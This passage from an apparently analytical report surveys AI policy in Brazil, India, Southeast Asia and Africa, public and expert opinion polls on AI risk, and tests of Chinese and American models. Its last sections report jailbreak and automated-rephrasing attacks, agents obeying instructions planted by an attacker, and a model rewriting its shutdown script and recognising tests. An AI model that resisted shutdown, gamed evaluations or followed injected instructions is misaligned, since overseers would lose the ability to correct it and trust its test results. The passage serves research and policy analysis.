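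The bill follows the EU in sorting systems by risk. It would ban social scoring by the state and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. High-risk uses include hiring, education, health care and criminal justice. Anyone affected by a high-risk system could ask for an explanation, contest its decision and request human review. AI companies would also have to pay for copyrighted works they use in training, which addresses the complaint that foreign firms take local material and keep the profits.

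Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" would have extra duties. The Senate's text defines that risk by its effects on fundamental rights and does not mention loss of control. A developer might still have to consider loss of control, since an uncontrolled system could violate many rights, but the definition does not require a test for it. The bill also leaves rules on online content that could affect free expression to separate legislation, which is almost the opposite of China's approach.

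Other Brazilian authorities used their own powers to set enforceable limits on some uses of AI before Congress agreed on a general law. The electoral court banned deepfakes from campaign material in February 2024, and candidates who break the rule can lose their registration or their seat. The data protection authority based its order against Meta that July on an older privacy law.

Regional texts are looser. About twenty Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Santiago Declaration in October 2023, which calls for ethical AI that reflects the region's cultures and needs. Latam-GPT, an open language model led by Chile's national AI centre, is a more practical response. Institutions across the region have supplied text for it. The model improves coverage of Latin American history and culture, but it still depends on an American company's work because its developers built it on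 Meta's Llama.

### India's reliance on existing law

India's electronics ministry decided in its November 2025 AI governance guidelines that the country did not need a general AI law for now and would rely mainly on existing laws on information technology, personal data and consumer protection. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "innovation over restraint", meaning that officials should prefer responsible innovation to caution, other things being equal. In February 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, described India's AI strategy as one of democratisation, scale and technological sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *Global South at the heart of India AI plan* (2026).

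The guidelines name loss of control as a category of risk, along with malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security. But they also call for an Indian risk framework that reflects real evidence of harm. That approach works well for fraud or biased lending, where investigators can learn from past cases, but poorly for the irreversible failure that Christiano fears.

India's spending follows the same order of priorities. In March 2024 the cabinet approved about $1.25 billion for the IndiaAI Mission, with the largest share going to computing power that start-ups and researchers can rent cheaply. In January 2025 India announced its AI Safety Institute, a hub that divides research among universities and other institutions. Early projects dealt with deepfake detection, bias and "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model.

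India relies on existing law for most AI risks, but its government has been stricter about content. In March 2024, shortly after Google's Gemini gave an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the ministry told platforms to get permission before releasing unreliable models to the public. This was close to Chinese licensing, but start-ups protested and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks. Binding rules that took effect in February 2026 require platforms to label synthetic images, sound and video. Platforms must also remove illegal content within three hours of an official or court order, down from 36.

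Like India's approach, Pakistan's AI policy of July 2025 emphasizes training, funding and adoption. Other governments in South Asia have been slower to settle on a policy.

### Southeast Asia and Singapore's exception

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance in February 2024. It has seven principles, starting with transparency and explainability, and advises companies to base the level of human oversight on the probability and severity of harm. A 2025 supplement on generative AI adds the risks of false answers, deepfakes, leaks of confidential data and copyright infringement. Neither document focuses on catastrophic risk. ASEAN decides by consensus, and a common law would have to suit members as different as Singapore and Laos. In October 2025, its leaders agreed to create a regional AI safety network.

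Singapore has gone much further on frontier AI. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from eleven countries, including the United States and China. The result was the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which divides the work into three layers:

- risk assessment, which includes measuring whether a model has dangerous abilities;
- development, which covers methods for building systems that do what people intend;
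- control, which covers ways to monitor a system in use and intervene if the other two layers fail.

Each layer applies to loss of control. Researchers might test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, train it not to, and then monitor its network traffic in case the training failed. The participants chose problems that rivals have an interest in solving together. A company loses little commercial advantage by explaining how to detect a deceptive model, and it benefits if its competitors avoid an accident. The consensus is a research agenda and does not limit what anyone may build.

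In January 2026 Singapore added a voluntary framework for AI agents. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access and to keep people accountable for it, as the appendix to China's Framework 3.0 did eight months later. Singapore also has binding rules, including a ban on deepfakes of candidates during elections, which parliament passed in October 2024. Whether Singapore belongs to the Global South is debatable. It is a member of the G77 group of developing countries at the United Nations, but it is also one of the richest countries in the world and already has the computers and specialists that most of its neighbours lack.

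Indonesia is closer to the general pattern. Its national AI strategy for 2020 to 2045 gives priority to health, public administration, education, food security and transport. Yet in January 2026 it became the first country to block Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after users used it to make sexualised images of real people. Malaysia blocked it a day later, and both governments restored access within weeks after receiving promises of better safeguards. Both blocks were enforcement, the last step on the scale. They show that a country without frontier developers can put pressure on a foreign developer by closing its own market, although blocking a website would not stop a dangerous system from operating elsewhere.

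| Government or body | Main emphasis | Binding rules | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | Adoption, skills and infrastructure | Malabo Convention, for states that ratified it | Not among the main risks |
| Kenya | AI industry and strategic autonomy | Data protection law; AI bill set aside | Little in the strategy's opening account of misuse |
| Brazil | Individual rights | Privacy law and election rules; AI bill pending at the end of 2025 | Systemic risk, defined by effects on rights |
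| India | Innovation and computing power | Existing laws, with new rules on synthetic media | Loss of control named in voluntary guidelines |
| ASEAN | Responsible use by companies | None in the guide | Not a focus |
| Singapore | Innovation with safety testing | Ban on election deepfakes, among others | Voluntary work on frontier safety and control |
| Indonesia | Development and public services | Existing internet rules, used against Grok | Not a focus of the national strategy |

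### A network to test AI in local use

Researchers from several of these regions launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Digital Watch's record of the event, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), lists five founding partners: Digital Futures Lab and the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, the Global Center on AI Governance and the International Innovation Corps.

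Urvashi Aneja, founder of Digital Futures Lab, said many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own AI safety institutes soon. Local organisations could fill some of the gap because they see how people use AI in clinics, schools and courts. The network plans to assess systems in those settings, help build local oversight and argue for its members' concerns in international forums.

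Translation alone may not make a system safe. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described a pregnant woman who tells a health chatbot that her waters have broken. In some local languages the phrase for this literally means "thrown away water", so a system that translates word for word could miss a medical emergency. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub said that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that her organisation works on 50. She also warned that a farming tool with a male voice might increase violence against women where relations between the sexes are very unequal. Neither speaker said how often such failures occur.

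The network's first five projects should provide better evidence. One will build multilingual benchmarks, and another will classify gender-related harms so that people can report them consistently. The others cover evaluation methods (including effects on labour markets), AI tools for health workers, and guidelines for public purchasing. Purchasing may matter most in the short run. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". A health ministry could impose a penalty by refusing to buy any chatbot that had not been tested in its patients' languages.

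Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called the network "timely but also late". He said that Kenya was the only Global South member of the international group of AI safety institutes. Singapore is also a member, so this is true only if Singapore is not counted as part of the Global South. Thigo argued that in AI the Global North consists of "two countries and a few companies". That definition would put most of Europe in the same group as Kenya, at least in its dependence on foreign models.

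The Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* describes the network as independent and led by civil society, but governments and companies have been close to it from the start. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission said his team had discussed the idea with the founders months earlier, and Microsoft was among the companies that offered support. The network will have to show that it can publish unfavorable results about a supporter's product.

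Official documents also draw on foreign money and advice. Kenya's strategy acknowledges support from German, EU, Canadian and British agencies, and UNESCO gave the African Union (AU) technical help. The AU's acknowledged contributors include Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance. Governments had their own reasons to adopt these texts, but the outside help makes similarities between the texts weaker evidence of a common Southern view.

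### Governments that have published little

Most governments in the Pacific, the Caribbean and Central Africa have published little of their own on AI risk. Regional texts fill part of the gap. UNESCO produced an AI policy roadmap for the Caribbean in 2021, and Cameroon, Chad, Gabon and several of their neighbours signed the Kigali declaration. Each signed alongside 51 other states, so the declaration is very weak evidence of any one government's priorities.

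A government may have no document on AI simply because it lacks the staff to write one. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people, and its officials must deal with rising seas before they can follow negotiations on AI standards. Small states may still take up distant or existential dangers. Vanuatu led the campaign for the opinion on climate change that the International Court of Justice issued in July 2025, because its government considered the threat immediate and saw a way to act on it.

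The Democratic Republic of the Congo is also missing from the Kigali signatories, probably for political reasons unrelated to AI. A few months earlier, it had broken off relations with Rwanda, the host, over Rwanda's support for rebels in eastern Congo. Scholars such as Ramlal and Kereopa-Yorke have described the concerns of the Caribbean and Oceania, but they do not speak for governments there. Other countries therefore cannot safely count any of these states as supporters of one of the three orderings.

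## What publics and experts in different countries say

A government's priorities may differ from those of its citizens or scientists, and surveys offer a way to compare them. Pollsters mostly ask about hope, worry and jobs, and seldom about loss of control. The results can depend on which question they ask. In September 2026, two American polling organisations each published a survey of 37 countries within a week of each other. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of its 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew Research Center found that people in 34 of its 37 countries tended to expect AI to leave fewer jobs rather than more (2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Both findings can be true, because people can enjoy using a chatbot and still expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

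### Worry is more common in rich countries

Western countries stand out for their worry in the Gallup results, as Diego-Rosell (2026) notes in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) gives a more detailed picture. It compares the medians for 18 high-income and 18 middle-income countries, using a survey that ran from February to June 2026.

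| Share of adults who | High-income median | Middle-income median |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to mean fewer jobs within 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| Are unsure about its effect on jobs | 22% | 34% |
| Expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| Are more concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
| Are more excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
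| Have heard nothing about it | 9% | 28% |

Some of the difference comes from people who have no opinion yet, but leaving out those who are unsure about jobs narrows the gap only from 19 points to about 16. Among the rest, roughly 71 per cent in the high-income countries and 55 per cent in the middle-income ones expect job losses. These figures are rough because each median may come from a different country. Worry could still grow as people learn more. In many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people are more likely to expect job losses, mainly because fewer of them are unsure.

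These answers are closer to the priorities of governments in the Global South than to those of the governments' critics. Kenyans, Nigerians and Filipinos are among the least likely to expect job losses, and only 13 per cent of Colombians think AI will widen the gap between rich and poor, compared with 46 per cent of Americans. A government that fears missing out on AI therefore faces little public alarm. But questions about jobs and inequality don't show whether people share Orembo's concern about automated decisions that nobody can appeal. Someone turned down by a credit-scoring program may not know that AI was involved.

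The American government's priorities match its public's mood less well. In June 2026, 52 per cent of Americans told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, while only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Concern has risen fastest among the young. Pew's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) puts concern among Americans under 35 at 55 per cent, up from 40 per cent in 2024. Among Swedes of the same age, it rose from 24 to 45 per cent in one year.

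### Which countries the surveys leave out

Pew's survey, the most recent detailed one, does not cover China, Russia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. It therefore provides no evidence about the countries where governments restrict political speech most heavily, and it includes only four African countries.

Ipsos, a polling company, found in its 2025 AI Monitor that 52 per cent of people across 30 countries said AI products made them nervous, two percentage points more than a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne found in 2025 that about three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced economies.

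The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, covers many more countries. Its interviewers work by telephone or face to face, so they can include people who are never online. In 2019, before ChatGPT was released, they asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Only 11 per cent in East Asia expected mostly harm, compared with 47 per cent in North America and 49 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean. Latin America was therefore about as worried as North America, which does not fit the idea of a hopeful South and an anxious West.

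| Survey | When people answered | Size | China | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | February to June 2026 | 42,151 adults in 36 countries, plus two American samples | No | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | March to April 2025 | 23,216 adults in 30 countries | In some waves | South Africa |
| KPMG and Melbourne | November 2024 to January 2025 | About 48,000 people in 47 countries | Yes | Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa |
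| World Risk Poll | 2019 | About 150,000 people in 142 countries | Yes | Most countries |

### A gap of 43 points between China and the United States

In a survey that Ipsos published in January 2022, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. The survey had roughly 1,000 respondents in each country, so chance could account for only a few points of that gap. The gap has also lasted, since Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites figures from the 2026 AI Index of more than 85 per cent for China and less than 45 per cent for the United States. It is less clear whether the Chinese respondents were representative of the country and said what they thought.

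Ipsos recruits its respondents online and cautions that its samples in countries such as China are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. About 73 per cent of people in China used the internet at the end of 2021. If the sample represented all of them, and people who were offline would have split evenly, the Chinese figure would fall from 78 to about 70 per cent. Even if nobody offline had agreed, it would be 57 per cent, 22 points above the American figure. The panel could also understate the country's optimism if educated Chinese people worry more than others, as educated people in many of Pew's middle-income countries do about jobs.

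People also use survey scales differently. Some tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would inflate the Chinese figure, while others avoid strong answers, which would lower it. A second survey gives some reassurance, because its respondents evidently did not agree with everything. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. While 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, close to the Ipsos result, only 35 per cent agreed with a worldwide pause in developing large AI systems.

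Translation probably matters less for a plain question about benefits and drawbacks than for one that uses technical terms. Corvino and Li found no literal Chinese equivalent for "transformative AI" and used "frontier AI" instead, which could easily suggest today's best models rather than a future upheaval. Translation would be a bigger problem in a survey about "AI safety", because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

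Fear of speaking freely is the hardest influence to measure. The students gave their WeChat identities to be paid, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that some may have chosen safe answers. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick estimated how large this effect can be for a very sensitive question. When they asked Chinese citizens directly, more than 90 per cent said they supported the Communist Party. When they asked only how many statements on a list respondents agreed with, so that nobody could tell which ones, support fell to between 50 and 70 per cent.

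Opinions about AI are less dangerous to express than opinions about the Party, so 20 points is a generous correction for people hiding their views out of fear. Subtracting 20 points from the online figure, and again assuming that people offline split evenly, gives about 56 per cent. The gap with the United States would then be 21 points, half its original size. The assumptions are only illustrative, but the remaining gap suggests that Chinese respondents' greater optimism is partly real.

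This kind of optimism can coexist with fear. Asterisk argues that optimism and fear can look identical from outside in people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A worker who expects AI to transform the economy may learn to use it eagerly because they are afraid of being left behind.

### Extinction ranks low in both countries

The students rank specific AI risks differently from their government. Surveillance or loss of privacy was the most common top concern, chosen by 27 per cent. Existential risk came second on first choices, but misinformation overtook it when Corvino and Li counted the full rankings. The Chinese government addresses misinformation in binding rules, but it is the country's main user of surveillance. The result is more credible because students named surveillance even though the survey was linked to their WeChat accounts.

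Among students surveyed at two elite Chinese universities, 17 per cent said they were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64 per cent were not. In a 2023 YouGov poll of Americans, 44 per cent considered it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. These results are only loosely comparable, because one poll asked about worry and the other about likelihood, they were a year apart, and the students do not represent the Chinese public. The students ranked misaligned AI below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics as a likely cause of human extinction, and American adults also put AI last in a similar 2023 poll by the research group Rethink Priorities.

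The safety community's ranking of AI risks is a minority view among the American public as well, but people can support strict precautions without sharing it. Between 51 and 61 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, depending on the poll and its wording. In late 2025, 64 per cent said in a poll for the Future of Life Institute that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute was campaigning for a ban, and "until proven safe" is easy to agree with, but the result is still far from the White House's position.

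A 2023 survey in China shows how much such wording matters. The Center for Long-Term AI, which Zeng Yi runs in Beijing, asked a Chinese sample about pausing "giant AI experiments". About 27 per cent supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and nearly 6 per cent wanted to stop all research on large models for six months. But 91 per cent wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in social services. Corvino and Li likewise found that 85 per cent of their students wanted the government to regulate AI. Respondents in China seem to be optimistic about the technology and to strongly want the state to control it, which fits Beijing's approach. However, support for regulation was also high in several American polls.

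Later surveys still find a gap in anxiety about AI in general. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) draws on an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets, including China, in July and August 2025. When asked how serious a problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" were, young Americans were among the most anxious and young Chinese were far less so. Respondents had to decide for themselves which dangers the phrase covered. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a comparison of Germany and China, participants rated separate statements instead. The Chinese participants considered AI that surpasses human intelligence moderately risky. All of those who rated misuse by criminals gave it the highest possible risk score, which suggests that very few people rated each statement.

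### Jobs have become a Chinese worry

Chinese opinion on the dangers of AI has changed most visibly over employment, although the figures vary widely. In a 2025 survey of some 11,800 working professionals by the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing, 85.5 per cent said they might become unemployed within three years because of AI, according to The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026). In S&P Global (2026), by contrast, only 9 per cent of Chinese aged 18 to 24 and 13 per cent of those aged 25 to 34 strongly agreed that AI might threaten their jobs, though more than a third in every age group agreed somewhat. The 85.5 per cent probably includes many people who are only slightly worried, because respondents had only to say that they might lose their jobs.

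The difference between Chinese and American attitudes depends on age. S&P Global reports that young Chinese feel less threatened than young Americans, while 55 per cent of Chinese aged 55 and over agree that AI could cost them their jobs, compared with 35 per cent of older Americans. Many of these older Chinese were starting work or raising families during the layoffs that Asterisk describes. Young Chinese also worry about work. In a 2025 *People's Daily* survey, cited in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, 72 per cent of young respondents named "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology" as a concern, behind only the cost of living and housing. That option combines two worries, so someone who cannot find a good job for other reasons would choose it too.

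China's policy advisers have moved in the same direction. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking roughly twelve influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks over the coming decade. They ranked employment sixth in early 2024. In early 2026 they ranked it second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other five, including catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, and it took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Still, these people inform regulation, and by 2026 Chinese rules already covered misinformation extensively but hardly touched employment.

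Several of Sheehan's contacts traced the change to Wuhan. After Baidu introduced driverless taxis there, a local taxi company published a letter in June 2024 accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. The phrase spread on social media, and spread further when one of the cars hit a pedestrian. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by ordering cars and cancelling them, but found no record of it. Collective action like that would have alarmed the Party far more than the letter.

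Officials then started to respond. The national "AI+" plan of August 2025 called for assessments of the employment risks of AI, and a later voluntary standard explained how to do them. The Beijing labour authorities publicised a case in which an arbitrator ruled that an employer could not dismiss someone merely because AI could now do the job. State media told companies and platforms not to spread panic. Chinese leaders therefore react to public opinion even without competitive elections, partly because censors monitor what makes people angry. But they treat fear of AI as a possible source of unrest, so a present harm becomes a higher priority for them once it threatens political order.

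### What AI researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, reports on the largest recent survey of AI researchers, which 4,260 people answered in June and July 2024. They were asked to say in their own words what single thing about AI worried them most. Malicious use was the most common answer (11 per cent), followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. They were also given a list of possible harms from a British public survey. The researchers and the British public chose the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

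In 2023, AI Impacts, an American research group, asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about disinformation. The safety community, however, reasons about expected loss, which implies that a 5 per cent chance of extinction should outweigh almost every other concern. Many researchers apparently don't reason that way, or don't take such estimates literally.

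Each survey has its own bias. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts acknowledges in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that nearly four times as many people ignored one of its surveys as answered it, though it had kept the invitation vague so that people's opinions would not affect whether they took part. O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 7.6 per cent. They also asked researchers for only one worry, so their survey does not measure how many rank existential risk second.

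The framing of a question also affects forecasts, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. In 2023, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When AI Impacts asked a similar-sounding question, about the full automation of every occupation, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116.

Both surveys are weak evidence about Chinese researchers. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, some 300 people, about 8 per cent of those who said where they worked, were in China, and all of them answered in English. The Center for Long-Term AI surveyed students and scholars in AI-related fields in China, and Corvino and Li date the results to May 2023. Of the respondents, 76 per cent believed that "strong AI", which included both human-level AI and superintelligence, was achievable, but most did not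 expect it before 2050.

The clearest regional difference in AI Impacts' surveys comes from 2016, when researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within about 30 years, while North Americans expected it to take 74. If early arrival were the main reason for fear, the Asian researchers should have been more afraid. Forecasts of when AI will arrive are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous people think it will be.

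### What American and Chinese leaders said by 2024

Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared experts in another way, by collecting their public statements for *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "artificial general intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment", followed a similar procedure for the United States, and gave preference to officials, senior academics and people likely to advise policymakers.

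Experts in both China and the United States have worried about an intelligence explosion and about systems that escape human control. Scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic. Don Beyer, an American congressman, said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too much to ignore. Fang Binxing, who is better known for designing much of China's internet censorship, wrote in 2020 that AI systems that would harm people to defend their own "right to survive" could bring disaster. One person can evidently be concerned about both political content and loss of control, and Chinese policy also covers both.

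The main difference Wasil and Durgin noticed was that Chinese texts also discussed content that breaks the Party's limits on speech. China's statements on international governance put more emphasis on equal access to AI.

Their method cannot show how common these opinions were. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they would have missed a scientist who thought the idea absurd, and they describe their selection as subjective. They also used only public sources, where people may not say what they privately think. A Chinese academic may avoid contradicting official policy, and an American executive testifying before the Senate has to consider investors.

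People's stated concerns are also a poor guide to what they work on. Fu Jie, one of the few researchers then working on AI safety in China, told Sixth Tone in January 2024 that awareness had grown noticeably among his colleagues (*AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future*). He estimated that he spent less than 30 per cent of his time on safety research, partly because he could not find enough funding for it.

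## Whether content control makes advanced AI safer

Experts in China and the United States name many of the same dangers, but they disagree about whether China's chatbot rules protect against the worst ones. Supporters can argue that a state that already licenses chatbots is better prepared than most to stop a dangerous model. Critics reply that testing for forbidden speech does not show whether a model is dangerous, and that a state with complete control over its AI may itself become a danger.

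### Turning a censor's tools to other risks

To keep a model from helping terrorists, a government has to know who is releasing models, have the models tested before release, and be able to withdraw them. The CAC can already do all of this for public chatbots. Chinese developers employ people to write test questions, filter training data and review answers, and could have them do the same for questions about nerve agents. Adding such a risk to the testing standard's list would not require a new agency. Foreign specialists who reviewed companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) commended several practices that Chinese regulation requires.

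Chinese institutions have also considered when AI development or deployment should stop. The risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI has "yellow lines", which call for stronger safeguards, and "red lines", beyond which developers should suspend development or deployment. Concordia AI reported that the expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which is close to the CAC, has proposed international emergency protocols that include halting deployment.

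The state also has a motive to keep advanced AI under control because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, the Party cannot control a system that has escaped its developers. *China narrows AI gap as US debates risks* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reports that the September article by Chen Yixin, the state security minister, covered both political rumours and AI that finds and "weaponises" software flaws. A ministry worried about both has little reason to regulate only one.

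But fear of losing control does not always lead to restraint. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes AI risk seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can "also feel the risks" that American companies discuss, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Schaefer's podcast also suggests that China might keep the details of a serious incident to itself, as it did with COVID-19. Such secrecy might protect the government but leave other countries exposed to the same fault.

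Censorship and weapons safeguards also need different degrees of reliability. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, draw on Margaret Roberts's idea that censorship can work through friction, discouraging most people by making information harder to get, even if determined people still find it. Weapons safeguards have to stop determined people too. China's standard lets a model answer up to 5 per cent of forbidden questions, which may be tolerable for political rumours. If each attempt to get weapons advice had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

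### What political refusals reveal

Political and safety refusals also seem to follow different rules. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compares Chinese models with Microsoft's Phi-4. The Chinese models refused even a plain factual question about what happened at Tiananmen Square, so the topic alone was enough to trigger a refusal. Phi-4 refused more as requests became more extreme. A safeguard against chemical weapons has to work more like Phi-4's refusals, because it should let a student ask how nerve agents affect the body but refuse a request for instructions to make them.

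A model's censorship can also vary by language. One Chinese model, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 sensitive political questions in English but refused some of the same topics in Chinese. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Controls that are weaker in English suit a regulator who cares mainly about readers in China, but they would not stop a terrorist who can write in English.

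Liu and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether models that strictly refuse political requests also have strong safeguards. They studied ten models, including four from American companies and four from Chinese ones. In one experiment, they wrote requests about lawful, non-violent political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for instance, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but not with the same petition in a Chinese one.

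The second part of the study tested how well refusals held up. A program rephrased refused requests to get round the safeguards, with at most 64 attempts each. The requests came from a separate set of 144 about authoritarian politics. The program eventually got answers to 74.5 per cent of the requests that the Chinese models had refused in English. Only Claude and Gemini were both strict and hard to trick, and across all ten models, strictness was essentially unrelated to how hard a model was to trick.

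Liu and colleagues call the attack results preliminary, and their requests did not cover biological weapons or self-replication. They also do not claim that Chinese regulation caused the refusals. Even the overall gap between countries is not robust. Chinese models refused political requests more than American models did, and this gap was 18.4 percentage points larger than the gap for other harmful requests. But when Liu and colleagues shuffled the country labels among the models, about a quarter of the arrangements produced a result at least as large. The 18.4-point difference also disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

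*ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for educational chatbots, shows a similar split. Chinese models scored between 94.7 and 99.7 per cent on refusing what they should refuse, and American models between 39.5 and 50.4 per cent. Under deliberate attack, however, GPT-5.4 scored 100 per cent and Claude 90.2 per cent, while several Chinese models scored between 40 and 70 per cent. Content rules may well make models behave better with ordinary schoolchildren, but they do not seem to make models more resistant to attack.

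High refusal rates can also make a censored model look safer than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models will help with propaganda campaigns, and most Chinese models helped less than Western ones. To find out why, the study added 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests, and concluded that political censorship explained part of the good results of two Chinese companies. Anyone who uses refusals to compare countries therefore has to count the political ones separately.

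### Safety tests of Chinese and American models

Direct tests of dangerous abilities are more useful, although every evaluator has its own interests. Concordia AI's monitoring platform, launched in 2025, covers 15 leading developers and four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It uses benchmarks to score each model's capability and safety, and combines the two scores into a risk index. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest index of any model had risen over a year by 31 per cent for cyber offence, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control.

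Both American and Chinese models had mixed results. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk. Cyber, biological and chemical risk from the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell. Biological risk from Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply, while the sharpest warning on loss of control concerned an American model, xAI's Grok. Chinese models should have done consistently better if Chinese licensing protected against these dangers, but they did not. By August 2026, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform a few weeks earlier, so a change of method may account for some of the rise.

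Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) examines one Chinese model more closely. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, but agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous abilities than the best models in all five areas tested (the platform's four domains and harmful manipulation). The model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

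Its safeguards were weaker than this suggests. Under attacks that adapted to its replies, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them. It often identified the shutdown test as a test, so neither figure reliably predicts its behaviour in real use.

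This assessment offers support to both sides of the argument. Guardrails raised resistance to attack by between 18 and 47 points, which supports the idea that a regulator could achieve a good deal by requiring them. But people who download the weights can run the model without them. About 70 per cent of derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese base models, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Political refusals trained into the weights may therefore spread abroad with every copy, without the filters that run on the developer's servers.

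CAISI has given the harshest assessment of Chinese safeguards, reporting in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. CAISI later described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, so a model can be heavily censored and still have very weak protection against misuse.

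CAISI is not neutral. Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate models from China, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" that showed why relying on foreign models was dangerous. The figures are also for models that DeepSeek has since replaced. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it placed the model about eight months behind the leading American models but published results only on ability and cost, so that evaluation does not show whether the safeguards had improved.

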